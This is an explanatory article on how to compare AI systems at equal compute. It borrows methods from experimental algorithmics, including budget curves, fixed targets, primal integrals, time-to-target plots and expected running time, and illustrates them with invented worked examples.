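# Comparing AI capabilities at equal compute: methods from the experimental study of algorithms

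## Why a result means little without its compute budget

Comparing AI systems at equal compute means judging them by what they achieve with the same amount of computation, whether it is used to build the systems or to run them. Most of the methods come from experimental algorithmics, which McGeoch, in *A Guide to Experimental Algorithmics*, defines as the use of experiments to study how algorithms perform. Specialists in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, began writing rules for such experiments in the late 1970s. They had competing programs, machines of very different speeds and no agreed way to decide which program was better, much as AI testers do now.

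Take two invented AI systems, A and B, and a benchmark of 100 tasks. The systems read and write text in tokens, chunks about as long as a word or part of one, and the tester limits the tokens that each system may spend on a task. Three different limits give these scores:

| Tokens allowed per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 38% | 22% |
| 1 million | 45% | 45% |
| 10 million | 47% | 63% |

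System A scores 45% at only one of the three token limits. A tester who allows 100,000 tokens would correctly report that A is well ahead, while one who allows ten million would correctly report that B is. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens multiplies the largest possible bill by ten, and A then solves two more tasks while B solves eighteen more.

Scores on some real benchmarks rise in this way with extra tokens, while scores on others barely change. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI were given far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, the average score rose by 11.9 percentage points between the usual limit of about 64,000 tokens and a limit of 5 million. On the mathematics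 benchmark FrontierMath, it rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, though that figure rests on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, it rose by 0.3 points between about 16 million and 30 million tokens. The two larger gains also varied widely between models, with a spread nearly as big as the average gain.

### Heuristics, instances and compute

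Operations researchers ran into the same difficulty with heuristics, which are procedures that look for good solutions quickly without guaranteeing the best one. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits each city in a set once, given the distances between them. A particular set of cities is called an instance, and it corresponds to one task in an AI benchmark. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10^16 different tours, so a program that must handle thousands of cities cannot check them all. Instead, it starts from some tour and keeps changing it. A longer run tends to find a shorter tour, though the improvements get smaller and smaller, so nobody can judge the program by the length of its tour without knowing how long it ran.

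The usual measure of effort for AI systems is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. According to a summary on the blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 judges that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do that many. Inference compute is what the finished model uses on a task, and testers often count it in tokens. A model is trained once but uses inference compute on every task, so two systems with the same training compute can differ a hundredfold in the compute they use to answer a question.

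### Four kinds of claim

Claims about AI that depend on compute come in four kinds, and each needs a different compute figure before anyone can check it.

A claim about a system's capability level, such as "45% on the benchmark", needs to include the inference compute allowed per task and the number of attempts.

To claim an efficiency gain is to say that a new method reaches the same result with less compute, such as a tenth as much. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, and Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that its rebuilt methods match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". The compute ratio in such a claim can depend on which result is held equal. In the invented table, A reaches 38% with 100,000 tokens and B needs more, so A is more efficient at that score. At 45% they look equally efficient. At 60% there is no ratio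 because A never reaches that score.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the compute budget. Suppose that A is last year's model and B is this year's. B scores 16 points lower than A at 100,000 tokens, the same at one million, and 16 points higher at ten million. These numbers are invented and exaggerated, but McFadyen and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern. Newer models usually pulled ahead at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress.

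The last kind of claim is that a model has, or has not, crossed a threshold, which may be an amount of training compute or a result on a test of dangerous abilities. On a test, the compute budget matters most when a model falls short. The UK AI Security Institute ran ten models on 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit. A model that fell short of some standard on those exercises at 50 million tokens might still meet it at 200 million.

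### Where the rules came from

Crowder, Dembo and Mulvey, three members of the Mathematical Programming Society's Committee on Algorithms, wrote the first rules for reporting computational experiments. They published an initial version in 1978, *Reporting computational experiments in mathematical programming*, and a fuller one in 1979, *On Reporting Computational Experiments with Mathematical Software*. In the 1979 abstract, they complained that many journal papers ranked competing software by computer runs, although no standards existed for conducting the runs or presenting the results.

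Five years later a dispute showed how much such standards mattered. Linear programming means maximising a quantity such as profit under limits such as stocks of raw material, where every relationship is a straight-line one. The established method was George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947. In April 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories presented a new algorithm. He proved that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and claimed that it was about 50 times faster than the simplex method on the largest problems tested. According to Schrijver's *The New Linear Programming Method of Karmarkar*, the published paper contained no computational details, and Karmarkar gave a few comparisons in lectures but refused to fully disclose his test problems, programs and running times. At a symposium at MIT in August 1985, E.M.L. Beale, a pioneer of commercial linear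 programming, said, "I habitually mistrust all secret mathematics".

At that symposium, Karmarkar remarked that mathematicians agree on what makes a proof convincing but not on what makes an experimental result convincing. Many of his listeners disputed this on the spot, and Schrijver agrees with them, since authors are expected to give the program, the test data, the type of computer, the output and the processor time. Karmarkar was partly right, though, because the written guidelines were then only six or seven years old.

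AT&T went on to sell KORBX, a supercomputer with eight processors and a program of the new type, at a multimillion-dollar price. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, recalls that the company kept claiming strong results without publishing them. When figures appeared in 1989, Shanno and two colleagues compared their own program with KORBX, and KORBX did worse. Shanno had a competing program to sell, and AT&T later asserted its patent against him, so his account is not neutral. He also reports that Robert Vanderbei, a member of the KORBX team, told him the product ran a simpler relative of Karmarkar's patented method, not the method itself. If so, buyers who took the speed of KORBX as evidence for Karmarkar's algorithm were judging a different one. Karmarkar's work still set off a wave of research on methods of this type, and Shanno's group later helped build one into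 the commercial solver CPLEX.

A committee of the Mathematical Programming Society then revised the rules. Lustig and Saltzman's *MPS Guidelines for Reporting Results of Computational Experiments* dates the draft to March 1989, after the claims about Karmarkar's algorithm. The final text, *Guidelines for reporting results of computational experiments* (1991), by Jackson, Boggs, Nash and Powell, gives authors, editors and referees a short set of principles for assessing computational tests.

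Comparing heuristics is more complicated because two programs may differ in the quality of their answers as well as in running time. Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995) wrote guidelines for such comparisons in *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, objected that races between algorithms reveal which one is faster but not why. Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, drew ten principles from more than a decade of experiments and refereeing. Johnson gives simulated annealing as a cautionary example. Several early papers dismissed this search method after using settings that severely limited its computing time, but with very long runs it did very well on the same kinds of problem.

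### Quality, effort and robustness

Barr and colleagues group measures of a heuristic's performance into solution quality, computational effort and robustness, and advise researchers to use measures from all three.

The natural measure of a solution's quality is the percentage gap between it and the best possible solution. If the shortest tour is 10,000 km long and the heuristic finds one of 10,500 km, the gap is 5%. Often nobody knows the length of the shortest tour, but it can be possible to prove a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. With a bound of 9,800 km, the same tour is 7.1% above the bound, so its true gap is between zero and 7.1%. Barr and colleagues warn that a gap of 20 to 30% from the bound is probably too large to be informative.

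Effort includes the time until the heuristic finds its best solution and also the total time of the run. Barr and colleagues want both, since readers have good reason to be suspicious when a fine solution turns up just before the reported end. They also suggest a ratio that describes how quickly a method closes in:

r(0.05) = time to come within 5% of the best solution found ÷ time to find that best solution

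Suppose a program takes 600 seconds to find its best tour but only 30 to find one at most 5% longer. A user who can accept the longer tour can stop after a twentieth of the time.

A heuristic is robust if it performs well on a wide range of instances without careful tuning. Researchers usually measure robustness by how much performance varies, and Barr and colleagues encourage them to report the types of problem on which a heuristic fails.

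All three groups have counterparts in AI testing. Quality is the score, effort is tokens or FLOP, and robustness is the consistency of results across tasks and across repeated runs of the same task. McFadyen and colleagues ran each model five times on each task in each test condition and treated a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs solved it, so that one lucky success did not count. Many evaluations still report a single score at a single budget. Barr and colleagues favour a graph of solution quality against time, which they consider perhaps the most illuminating exhibit. The same graph for an AI system, with tokens on the horizontal axis, is a budget curve. The invented table gives three points on each of two budget curves that cross.

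### Where AI agents resemble heuristics, and where they do not

Simple heuristics stop on their own. For example, a program that improves a tour by exchanging pairs of connections halts once no exchange makes the tour shorter. Barr and colleagues point out that more complex heuristics often have no such end and search until they reach an arbitrary stopping point, which the experimenter has to choose. The same is true of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, often using tools. In the experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, an agent could submit up to 999 answers. Its run ended when the token budget ran out, when a second model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent, or, in runs where the agent learned whether it was right, at the first correct answer. The experimenters chose all these rules, and the same agents would have earned different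 scores under other rules.

AI agents differ from tour-finding programs in a way that limits which of the old rules AI testers can borrow. A tour-finding program can add up the length of any tour it has built, so it can keep the shortest one and never end up worse than it was. An agent working without feedback can't measure its answers this way. When McFadyen and colleagues counted an agent's last submission, or its first, instead of its best, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was greatest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A budget curve that can only rise therefore depends partly on the decision to credit the best answer.

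AI benchmarks also have no known optimum like the shortest tour. The maximum score is 100%, but nobody knows what share of the tasks a given model could solve with unlimited compute, and no mathematical bound narrows the range. A flattening curve is weak evidence of a ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, the curve of Anthropic's Opus 4 levelled off before the 5-million-token limit when the model received no feedback, but was still climbing at the limit when the model learned whether each answer was right. The plateau came from the protocol (the full set of test rules) at least as much as from the model.

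Secrecy is the hardest difference to work around. Hooker complained in 1995 that commercial programs contain features that vendors keep secret, which makes comparisons with them nearly worthless as science. A researcher who bought such a program could still time it on his own machine, but an outsider can't do the same with the training run of a large AI model. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. The wiki page *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* on systems-analysis.ru adds that the launch materials omitted the type of chip, the total training FLOP and the duration of the final run. It also says that the tenfold saving came from small-scale experiments that pointed to what the new methods could reach. Schrijver's list includes the program, the type of computer and the processor time, and all of these are missing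 for Muse Spark.

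## Decide what to hold fixed: the budget, the target or neither

An experimenter comparing AI systems can fix the compute they use, the score they must reach, or neither. In a fixed-budget design, every system gets the same compute and the experimenter compares their scores. In a fixed-target design, the experimenter chooses a score in advance and compares the compute each system needs to reach it. That amount of compute is called time to target, even when it is measured in tokens. With neither fixed, the experimenter runs the systems over a range of budgets and compares their full curves of score against budget.

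### One pair of systems, opposite verdicts

This example uses a new pair of invented systems, again called A and B. A solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks with 1 million tokens per task and 45% with 10 million. B solves 25% and 60% with the same budgets. A leads by 15 points when the budget is fixed at 1 million tokens per task and trails by 15 when it is fixed at 10 million.

A fixed target requires an estimate of what happens between the two measured budgets. Log-linear interpolation assumes that multiplying the tokens by a given factor always adds the same number of points. With x for the number of tokens in millions, this gives:

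A's score = 40 + 5 × log₁₀(x)

B's score = 25 + 35 × log₁₀(x)

B therefore reaches 40% when log₁₀(x) is 15 ÷ 35, or 0.43, which means 2.7 million tokens. The same sum for other targets gives this table:

| Target | Tokens A needs | Tokens B needs | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 million | 2.7 million | A, by a factor of 2.7 |
| 42.5% | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | neither |
| 45% | 10 million | 3.7 million | B, by a factor of 2.7 |
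| 55% | more than 10 million | 7.2 million | B, by a factor of at least 1.4 |

Raising the target from 40% to 45% reverses which system needs fewer tokens, but the size of the advantage stays the same. At 55%, A's runs are censored, meaning they hit the budget before reaching the target, so we know only that A needs more tokens than the budget allowed. Extrapolating A's line suggests it would reach 55% after a billion tokens, about 140 times as many as B needs, but nobody has run A that far.

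All of these results follow from the budget curves, which cross at about 3.2 million tokens, so A is the better choice below that budget and B above it.

The right design depends on the claim. A fixed budget is enough to measure a capability level. Measuring an efficiency gain requires a fixed target, because "B is 2.7 times as efficient as A" is true at a target of 45% and false at 40%. Measuring a rate of progress requires the curves, or at least several targets.

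A test at one fixed budget can show that a system has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability. To argue that a system has not crossed it, testers need a curve of performance against budget that runs up to the largest budget a determined user could obtain, and the conclusion holds only up to that budget. A threshold stated in training FLOP is checked by counting the operations used in training, so none of the three designs applies.

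### Johnson's objections to both simple designs

Two of the "pet peeves" in Johnson's guide, common practices that he considers misguided, concern stopping rules. He objects to running time as a stopping criterion because "run the code for an hour" is not a well-defined algorithm. On a different machine, or with a more efficient version of the same program, an hour allows a different amount of search and gives a different result. Researchers often give every algorithm the same 60 minutes in the hope of being fair, but Johnson replies that on a machine ten times faster all of them would probably do better and their ranking might change substantially. With the invented systems, A wins under a one-hour limit when both generate a million tokens an hour, but B wins under the same limit on hardware ten times as fast.

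His remedy is to stop each run after a set number of operations, such as branching steps or neighbourhoods searched (a neighbourhood is the set of solutions one small change away from the current one). The experimenter then measures both running time and solution quality as functions of that count. The experimenter can still include a table for a particular running time, provided that it lists the count each algorithm reached in that time. Other researchers can rerun the algorithms to the same counts and see how much of any difference comes from their machines.

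A token limit is an operation count that keeps its meaning when the hardware changes, but not every operation count gives a fair comparison. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that use a language model to write and improve programs over many rounds. On one problem, the same dollar budget paid for 53 rounds of one method, 60 of another and 80 of the third. Stopping every method after 50 rounds would have let some spend much more than others. They counted tokens at fixed prices instead, so that a later price cut would not change the result.

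Johnson also objects to giving a heuristic the optimal value and stopping the run as soon as it finds a solution that good, as was done in some papers. Real users would not run the heuristic if they already knew the optimum, so they could never stop it this way. The practice also makes running times irreproducible, since two similar instances can show very different times merely because somebody has already solved one of them.

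The AI counterpart is an agent that stops when the grader marks its answer correct, as in some of the runs by McFadyen and colleagues. How far the objection applies depends on the task. A programmer whose code must pass a given set of tests can tell when to stop, as can a mathematician with proof-checking software, but someone asking for a medical opinion can't. For tasks of that last kind, the compute used up to the first correct answer understates what a user would need.

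### The case for fixed targets

The group behind COCO, a platform for testing numerical optimisation programs, favours fixing the target. These programs look for the lowest value of a function that they can only probe one point at a time. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) represents a fixed budget as a vertical line and a fixed target as a horizontal line on a graph of quality against effort.

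They prefer the horizontal line because a ratio of probe counts has a clear meaning. If one algorithm needs 1,000 probes and another 7,000, the first is seven times as fast. But if one algorithm reaches a function value half as large as another's, we can't say how much better that is, because we don't know how much harder the smaller value is to reach. That depends on the function, the quality measure and where on the scale the two values lie.

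The argument for fixing the target is weaker for AI benchmarks that count solved tasks. If a system goes from solving 45 tasks out of 100 to solving 60, a user can understand the improvement without converting it into compute. The argument is stronger for scores from a marking scheme, where the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 has no clear meaning. Even with counted tasks, the 15 extra tasks may be much harder than the first 45.

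Hansen and colleagues avoid much of what Johnson complains about. They count probes instead of seconds. A companion paper on the platform, also titled *COCO* (2016), calls the procedure budget-free, meaning that it prescribes no number of probes. A single run also gives a probe count for every target it reaches, so they don't have to choose between an easy target and a hard one. But they still credit an algorithm as soon as it reaches a target, even if a user could not have known that it had.

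With a very large budget, an algorithm may finish the problem long before the limit, and the final score doesn't show how early it finished. Hansen and colleagues therefore set a final target and record the compute used to reach it. An algorithm may never reach a very hard target. In that case, they suggest running it for longer, or combining failed and successful runs to estimate the compute needed if it is restarted until it succeeds. They also mention using the final quality instead, but only to rank the algorithms, because it doesn't show how many times more compute one needs than another.

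### Averaging over the whole curve

A table of many curves is hard to read. In 2013, Timo Berthold proposed reducing each curve to one number, the primal integral, which is the average gap over the whole run between the best solution found so far and the best known solution. "Primal" refers to actual solutions rather than proven bounds.

The 12th DIMACS Implementation Challenge, a contest held in 2021 and 2022, used a version of it. The main event concerned vehicle routing, which means planning delivery rounds for trucks of limited capacity so that the total distance is as short as possible. According to DIMACS, the research centre that ran the contest, a controller program checked each solution as it came in, recorded the time and killed the solver at its limit. Thyssens, Falkner and colleagues (2023), in *Routing Arena*, give the formula:

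PI = 100 × ( [z₀(t₁ − t₀) + z₁(t₂ − t₁) + … + zₙ(T − tₙ)] ÷ (T × z\*) − 1 )

T is the time limit, z\* is the length of the best known solution, and z₁ to zₙ are the lengths of the successively better solutions the solver finds at times t₁ to tₙ, with t₀ = 0. The starting value z₀ is a convention. The challenge set it at 1.1 times z\* and accepted only solutions better than that (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026, *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*), so a solver that never came within 10% of the best known solution scored 10, the worst possible result.

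Suppose the best known routes total 10,000 km and the time limit is 100 seconds. Solver P finds routes of 10,500 km after 10 seconds and 10,200 km after 40 seconds. Its gap is 10% for the first 10 seconds, 5% for the next 30 and 2% for the last 60, so its primal integral is (100 + 150 + 120) ÷ 100 = 3.7. Solver Q finds routes of 10,300 km after 10 seconds and never improves on them. Its integral is (100 + 270) ÷ 100, which is also 3.7, although P ends with routes 100 km shorter.

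The tie depends on the time limit. With a limit of 50 seconds Q wins by 4.4 to 5.4, and with 200 seconds P wins by 2.85 to 3.35. So an average over the curve still depends on the choice of budget.

Real contests show similar effects. Rascoussier and colleagues rescored 8,800 one-hour runs on a harder routing problem. On one group of instances with 1,000 customers, two solvers had nearly the same average integral, but one came within 1% of the best known solution in every run and the other never did. (The successful solver was their own, though an independent program checked every solution.)

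They also tested the 10% rule and found that it gave the worst score to 996 of the 8,800 runs, whether the solver had found nothing or had improved steadily without getting within 10%. The weakest of four solvers scored 3.4 times worse than the next weakest under a measure without the cut-off. With the cut-off, it scored only 1.3 times worse, and the two swapped ranks on one group of instances. In tests by Thyssens and colleagues, a neural method whose final routes were 188% longer than the best known ones scored 10, no worse than a method stuck at 11% would have.

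Thyssens and colleagues object that the formula encourages methods to find their last solution close to the time limit. This objection seems mistaken because, as they point out, moving any improvement earlier lowers the integral.

The comparison also needs a rule for setting the reference value z\*. Johnson warns that the best known solution changes over time, and that readers can't tell whether it is equally good for every instance. The challenge fixed its values before the runs. DIMACS's *CVRP Competition Updates* (2022) reports that one team posted better solutions for six problems in December 2021, and that the scoring scripts would use these along with the other current records. A solver that beats a fixed value has a negative gap from then on. When Rascoussier and colleagues replaced 54 of their 212 reference values with better ones found during the experiment, every solver's average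 got worse, but no ranking changed.

The solver with the lowest integral does not always win. DIMACS's *Results for all tracks* lists a solver called AILS-II in third place in the final phase of the main event, although it had the lowest average and the lowest median integral. The organisers decided the places by ranking the solvers on each instance and adding up points for the ranks.

### The same average in searches with language models

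Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same measure upside down. They divide each program's result by a reference value, usually a human record, so that 1 means equal to the reference and higher is better. Then they take the area under the best-so-far curve from zero to the budget B and divide it by B:

normalized AUC = (1 ÷ B) × area under the best-so-far score from 0 to B

The area under the curve (AUC) measures the average quality of the best result so far, whereas the primal integral measures the average shortfall. The horizontal axis is money spent on the language model rather than seconds.

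The two measures also treat a slow start differently. Zhang and colleagues give an invalid program a score of zero, while the DIMACS rule treats a solver with no solution as only 10% behind. If P and Q score zero for the first 10 seconds, as they would under Zhang and colleagues' rule, both get an AUC of 0.874. Those 10 seconds account for 0.1 of the 0.126 shortfall from 1, but only 1 point of the 3.7 in the primal integral. A method that starts slowly and finishes well will therefore look worse under the AUC.

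The CostAda method had the best final average on all 16 combinations of problem and language model, but the highest AUC on only 15. On the other, another method led early and CostAda overtook it late in the run. Each setting had only three runs, so the small differences are weak evidence.

The weighting of budgets in an average can matter as much as the quantity being averaged. For the invented systems A and B, counting every token between 1 and 10 million equally gives B an average of 48.7% and A 43.4%. If every multiplication of the budget by the same factor counts equally, as on a logarithmic axis, both systems average exactly 42.5%. Rascoussier and colleagues interpret the weighting as a guess about when somebody will interrupt the run. With equal weight per token, an interruption is equally likely at any moment, while logarithmic weighting makes early interruptions more likely. Logarithmic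 weighting also requires a smallest budget, and in one of their worked examples the choice of that budget changed the sign of the score.

### A rule for choosing, and what to fix before the runs

Evaluators should fix the budget when readers know their limit, such as a deadline or a price per task, and fix the target when readers know the result they need, such as a complete proof or a working program. When readers will have different budgets, or the claim is about progress over time, evaluators should publish the curves. An average over the curve is a useful supplement, but Rascoussier and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the final gap and the share of runs that reached a stated target.

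Evaluators have to set the target before they see the results, because once the curves for A and B are visible, A's developer will prefer a 40% target and B's developer a 45% one. Sometimes an outside standard sets the target. If not, Hansen and colleagues offer a method that needs only a reference algorithm and a list of budgets. For each budget, it picks the easiest target that takes the reference algorithm more than that budget, on average, to reach. Any algorithm that reaches the target within the budget has beaten the reference.

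With A as the reference and targets in whole percentage points, a budget of 1 million tokens gives a target of 41%, and 10 million tokens gives 46%. B needs 2.9 million tokens to reach 41%, so it fails at the smaller budget. It needs 4.0 million to reach 46%, so it beats A at the larger budget. The drawback is that the targets depend on which reference the tester picks.

The budgets should range from the smallest anyone would use in practice to the largest anyone could plausibly use, with several in between, because interpolating over a factor of ten is a guess. Johnson recommends spending the first half of the planned time on exploratory experiments, and trial runs on tasks outside the final test are a good way to find where the curves bend. If a system fails to reach the target at the largest budget, the result is a lower bound, such as "more than 10 million tokens", not an extrapolated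 number.

One long run can supply results for every smaller budget, but only if the system doesn't plan around its limit. CostAda does, and Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by also running it with half the budget from the start. In 14 of 16 comparisons, these runs were at least as good as the full-budget runs cut off at half their budget. When a system plans around its limit, the most important budgets need separate runs.

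Before the final runs, the tester should write down the unit of compute, the budgets, the targets, the reference values and the score given to a run that produces nothing. Rascoussier and colleagues fixed their 1% target in advance, but they chose the rule for picking out solvers with similar integrals after seeing the data, and they call that part of the analysis exploratory. A tester who thinks of a better target after the final runs can likewise use it and label that analysis exploratory.

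## Measure time to target over repeated runs

Heuristics and AI agents both make random choices, so one run is not enough to measure time to target, even when the target is fixed. The same agent may finish a task with 1 million tokens on one attempt and need 6 million on the next. A tester needs repeated runs to see how these values are distributed.

### The time-to-target plot

Aiex, Resende and Ribeiro (2005), in *tttplots*, published a small program that draws this spread as a time-to-target plot. They timed heuristics in seconds, but the procedure works equally well in tokens:

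1. Choose one instance and one target.
2. Run the method n times, giving each run a different random seed (the number that sets off its random choices) so that the runs are independent. Record the time at which each run reaches the target.
3. Sort the times from shortest to longest.
4. Give the i-th time the probability p(i) = (i − ½) ÷ n.
5. Plot each probability against its time.

Suppose ten runs of an agent reach the target after 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.0, 2.7, 3.3, 4.4 and 6.3 million tokens. The third-lowest token count has a cumulative probability of 0.25 and the eighth-lowest 0.75, so the agent has roughly a 25% chance of finishing within 1.1 million tokens and a 75% chance within 3.3 million.

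Real plots use more runs. *A Pareto-metaheuristic for a bi-objective winner determination problem* (2012) plots 200 runs for two settings of a search program. On one instance, one setting reached the target within 300 seconds in about 95% of runs, and the other in only 62%.

Aiex and colleagues then fit a curve to the points, the shifted exponential distribution:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t − M) ÷ L]

F(t) is the probability that a run has reached the target by time t. M is a start-up time before which no run succeeds, and L is the average further time a run needs. The program estimates M and L by plotting the sorted times against −ln(1 − p), which gives a straight line with slope L and intercept M if the curve fits. It calculates the slope from the points at p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 so that a few extreme runs don't distort it. In the example, the slope is (3.3 − 1.1) ÷ (1.39 − 0.29), or 2.0, and the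 intercept is 1.1 − 2.0 × 0.29, or about 0.5. The fitted average, M + L, is therefore 2.5 million tokens, compared with an actual average of 2.45 million over the ten runs.

The plot is least certain for the slowest runs. By the formula in *tttplots*, one standard deviation is about 0.4 million tokens for the third point and 2.8 million for the tenth. Aiex and colleagues advise against using these one-standard-deviation bands as a formal test, because neighbouring points tend to deviate in the same direction. *Dynamic Local Search for the Maximum Clique Problem* (2011) instead used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. With 100 runs on each of two instances, the test found no significant departure from an exponential distribution.

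### What an exponential fit implies

Once a run that follows this curve is past its start-up time, its chance of finishing in the next stretch no longer depends on how long it has been going. In the example, a run that has used its first 0.5 million tokens has a 39% chance of finishing in each further million. Restarting it would not improve that chance and would use another 0.5 million tokens on start-up.

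Parallel runs are more useful. If k copies start together and the first to finish ends the search, the average wait is M + L ÷ k. Only the search gets shorter, since every copy must complete the start-up. *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (2026) uses this formula for 384 copies of a solver working on a puzzle about placing points on a grid. Ten copies of the example agent would cut the average wait from 2.5 million to 0.7 million tokens' worth of time, but together they would use 7 million tokens.

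Some methods also start slowly. *Unweighted Stochastic Local Search can be Effective for Random CSP Benchmarks* (2014) compares a simple solver, which almost immediately reached a constant chance of success per unit of time, with one that adjusts its strategy as it runs and had a longer slow period at the start. An agent that must read a large codebase before changing any of it has a similar slow start.

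### The chance that one method beats another

The plots of two methods often cross, so neither is faster at every probability. Ribeiro and Rosseti (2015) described a numerical method for finding the probability that one algorithm reaches the target sooner than another, and *tttplot* (Martinez, 2016) presents a package for the statistical language R based on their work. The simplest way to estimate this probability from recorded run times is to compare every run of one method with every run of the other. If A took 1, 3 and 8 million tokens and B took 2, 4 and 5 million, A was faster in five of the nine pairs. Its estimated probability of being faster is therefore 56%, although its average (4 million) is higher than B's (3.7 million).

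If the times to target for A and B are exponentially distributed with no start-up time, the chance that A reaches the target first is L_B ÷ (L_A + L_B), where L_A and L_B are the mean times. If A needs 2 million tokens on average and B needs 6 million, B still reaches the target first a quarter of the time.

### Counting the runs that fail

In practice, many runs hit their token limit before reaching the target, so their times are censored. Suppose five runs each have a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed after 2, 4 and 6 million, and two fail. The successes average 4 million tokens, but this ignores the failures. Counting each failure as 10 million gives an average of 6.4 million, but this treats the failed runs as if they had succeeded at the limit.

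Expected running time deals with this by asking what a user would spend by starting again after every failure:

expected running time = compute spent in all runs ÷ number of successful runs

*Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) gives the formula in this form, counting each failed run at its budget. In the example, the result is 32 ÷ 3, or 10.7 million tokens. With a success rate of p, a user has on average (1 − p) ÷ p failures before each success, so 4 + (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 10 gives the same figure.

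*Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) points out that the result depends on where the failed runs stopped. With a limit of 6 million tokens, the same three runs would have succeeded and the expected running time would be 8 million tokens. Hansen and colleagues consider this dependence a fault if the stopping rule is a trivial detail and a merit if the rule matters in practice. They also warn that a limit imposed only for the benchmark can make a method look worse than it is, particularly when fewer than half its runs succeed.

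Runs sometimes stop at different points for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server failure. The Kaplan–Meier method, from medical statistics, uses the data from each run up to the point where it stopped. Suppose two of ten runs succeed at 1 million tokens, four crash at 2 million, and one of the remaining four succeeds at 3 million. The share still unsolved is 8/10 × 3/4, or 60%, so the estimated success rate by 3 million tokens is 40%. Counting the crashes as failures would give 30%, and dropping them would give 50%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to AI agents in episodes of up to 20 steps. It treats episodes in which the agent never made the move under study as censored, meaning that observation ended before the move occurred.

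### Expected cost and the cost of near-certainty

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models, with money in place of time. It divides the average cost of one attempt by the success rate, so the cost is infinite when a model never succeeds. The paper also allows a human expert to solve a problem where that is cheaper. With that option, the expected cost per problem on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, even though o3-mini costs more per token.

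An average does not tell a user how much to set aside to be nearly sure of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 1% gives the repeated-run formula:

cost of a 99% chance = cost per attempt × ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Three invented agents attempt the same task, and every attempt uses its full allowance:

| Agent | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Expected cost | Cost of a 99% chance |
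|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 million | 20% | 5 million | 20.6 million |
| Y | 5 million | 50% | 10 million | 33.2 million |
| Z | 5 million | 90% | 5.6 million | 10 million |

The number of attempts must be whole, so 20.6 rounds up to 21, and X would need 21 million tokens. Y would need 35 million for seven attempts. X uses fewer tokens than Y on both measures, even though Y has a much higher score. X uses slightly fewer tokens than Z on average, but a user who needs to be nearly certain of reaching the target would need twice as many tokens with X as with Z.

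The success rate in both formulas must be for one task, or for tasks of equal difficulty. If an agent always solves half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%. The formula then gives a 99% chance of success after seven attempts, but the agent will still fail half the tasks however many attempts it makes.

For a whole set of problems, Hansen and colleagues simulate the restarts one problem at a time. They draw a recorded run at random. If it failed, they add the compute it used to the total and draw again until they get a success. They repeat this a hundred or a thousand times, then combine the results in one graph of the share of problems solved within each budget, counting problems that were never solved in the total. This extends the time-to-target plot from one instance to many. Other researchers also extend the original plots in *Extending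 time-to-target plots to multiple instances*, which is listed in MaRDI's *Tttplots-compare* record.

### Somebody has to recognise the success

Both formulas assume that the user stops at the first correct answer, so Johnson's objection to known targets applies to them too. With a reliable checker, such as a set of software tests, 5 million tokens allow five attempts by X and give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, against 50% for one attempt by Y. Without a checker, picking one of X's five answers at random succeeds 20% of the time, so Y is the better choice. Taking the most common answer can help if the wrong answers are all different, but Erol and colleagues found that majority voting brought little or no economic benefit.

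A checker that makes mistakes also favours the stronger agent. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 20% of X's attempts produce a right answer, another 4% produce a wrong answer that passes, so a sixth of X's accepted answers are wrong. For Y, the share is about one in 21. Further attempts don't improve these proportions, because the user stops at the first answer the checker accepts.

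### What a few runs can prove

Five failures in five attempts are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 45% success rate would fail five times in a row 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be anything up to about 45%. X, which succeeds on one attempt in five, would fail five times in a row a third of the time. At a 45% success rate, eight attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success.

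More failures lower the limit slowly. Twenty failures in a row are still consistent with success rates up to 13.9%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300.

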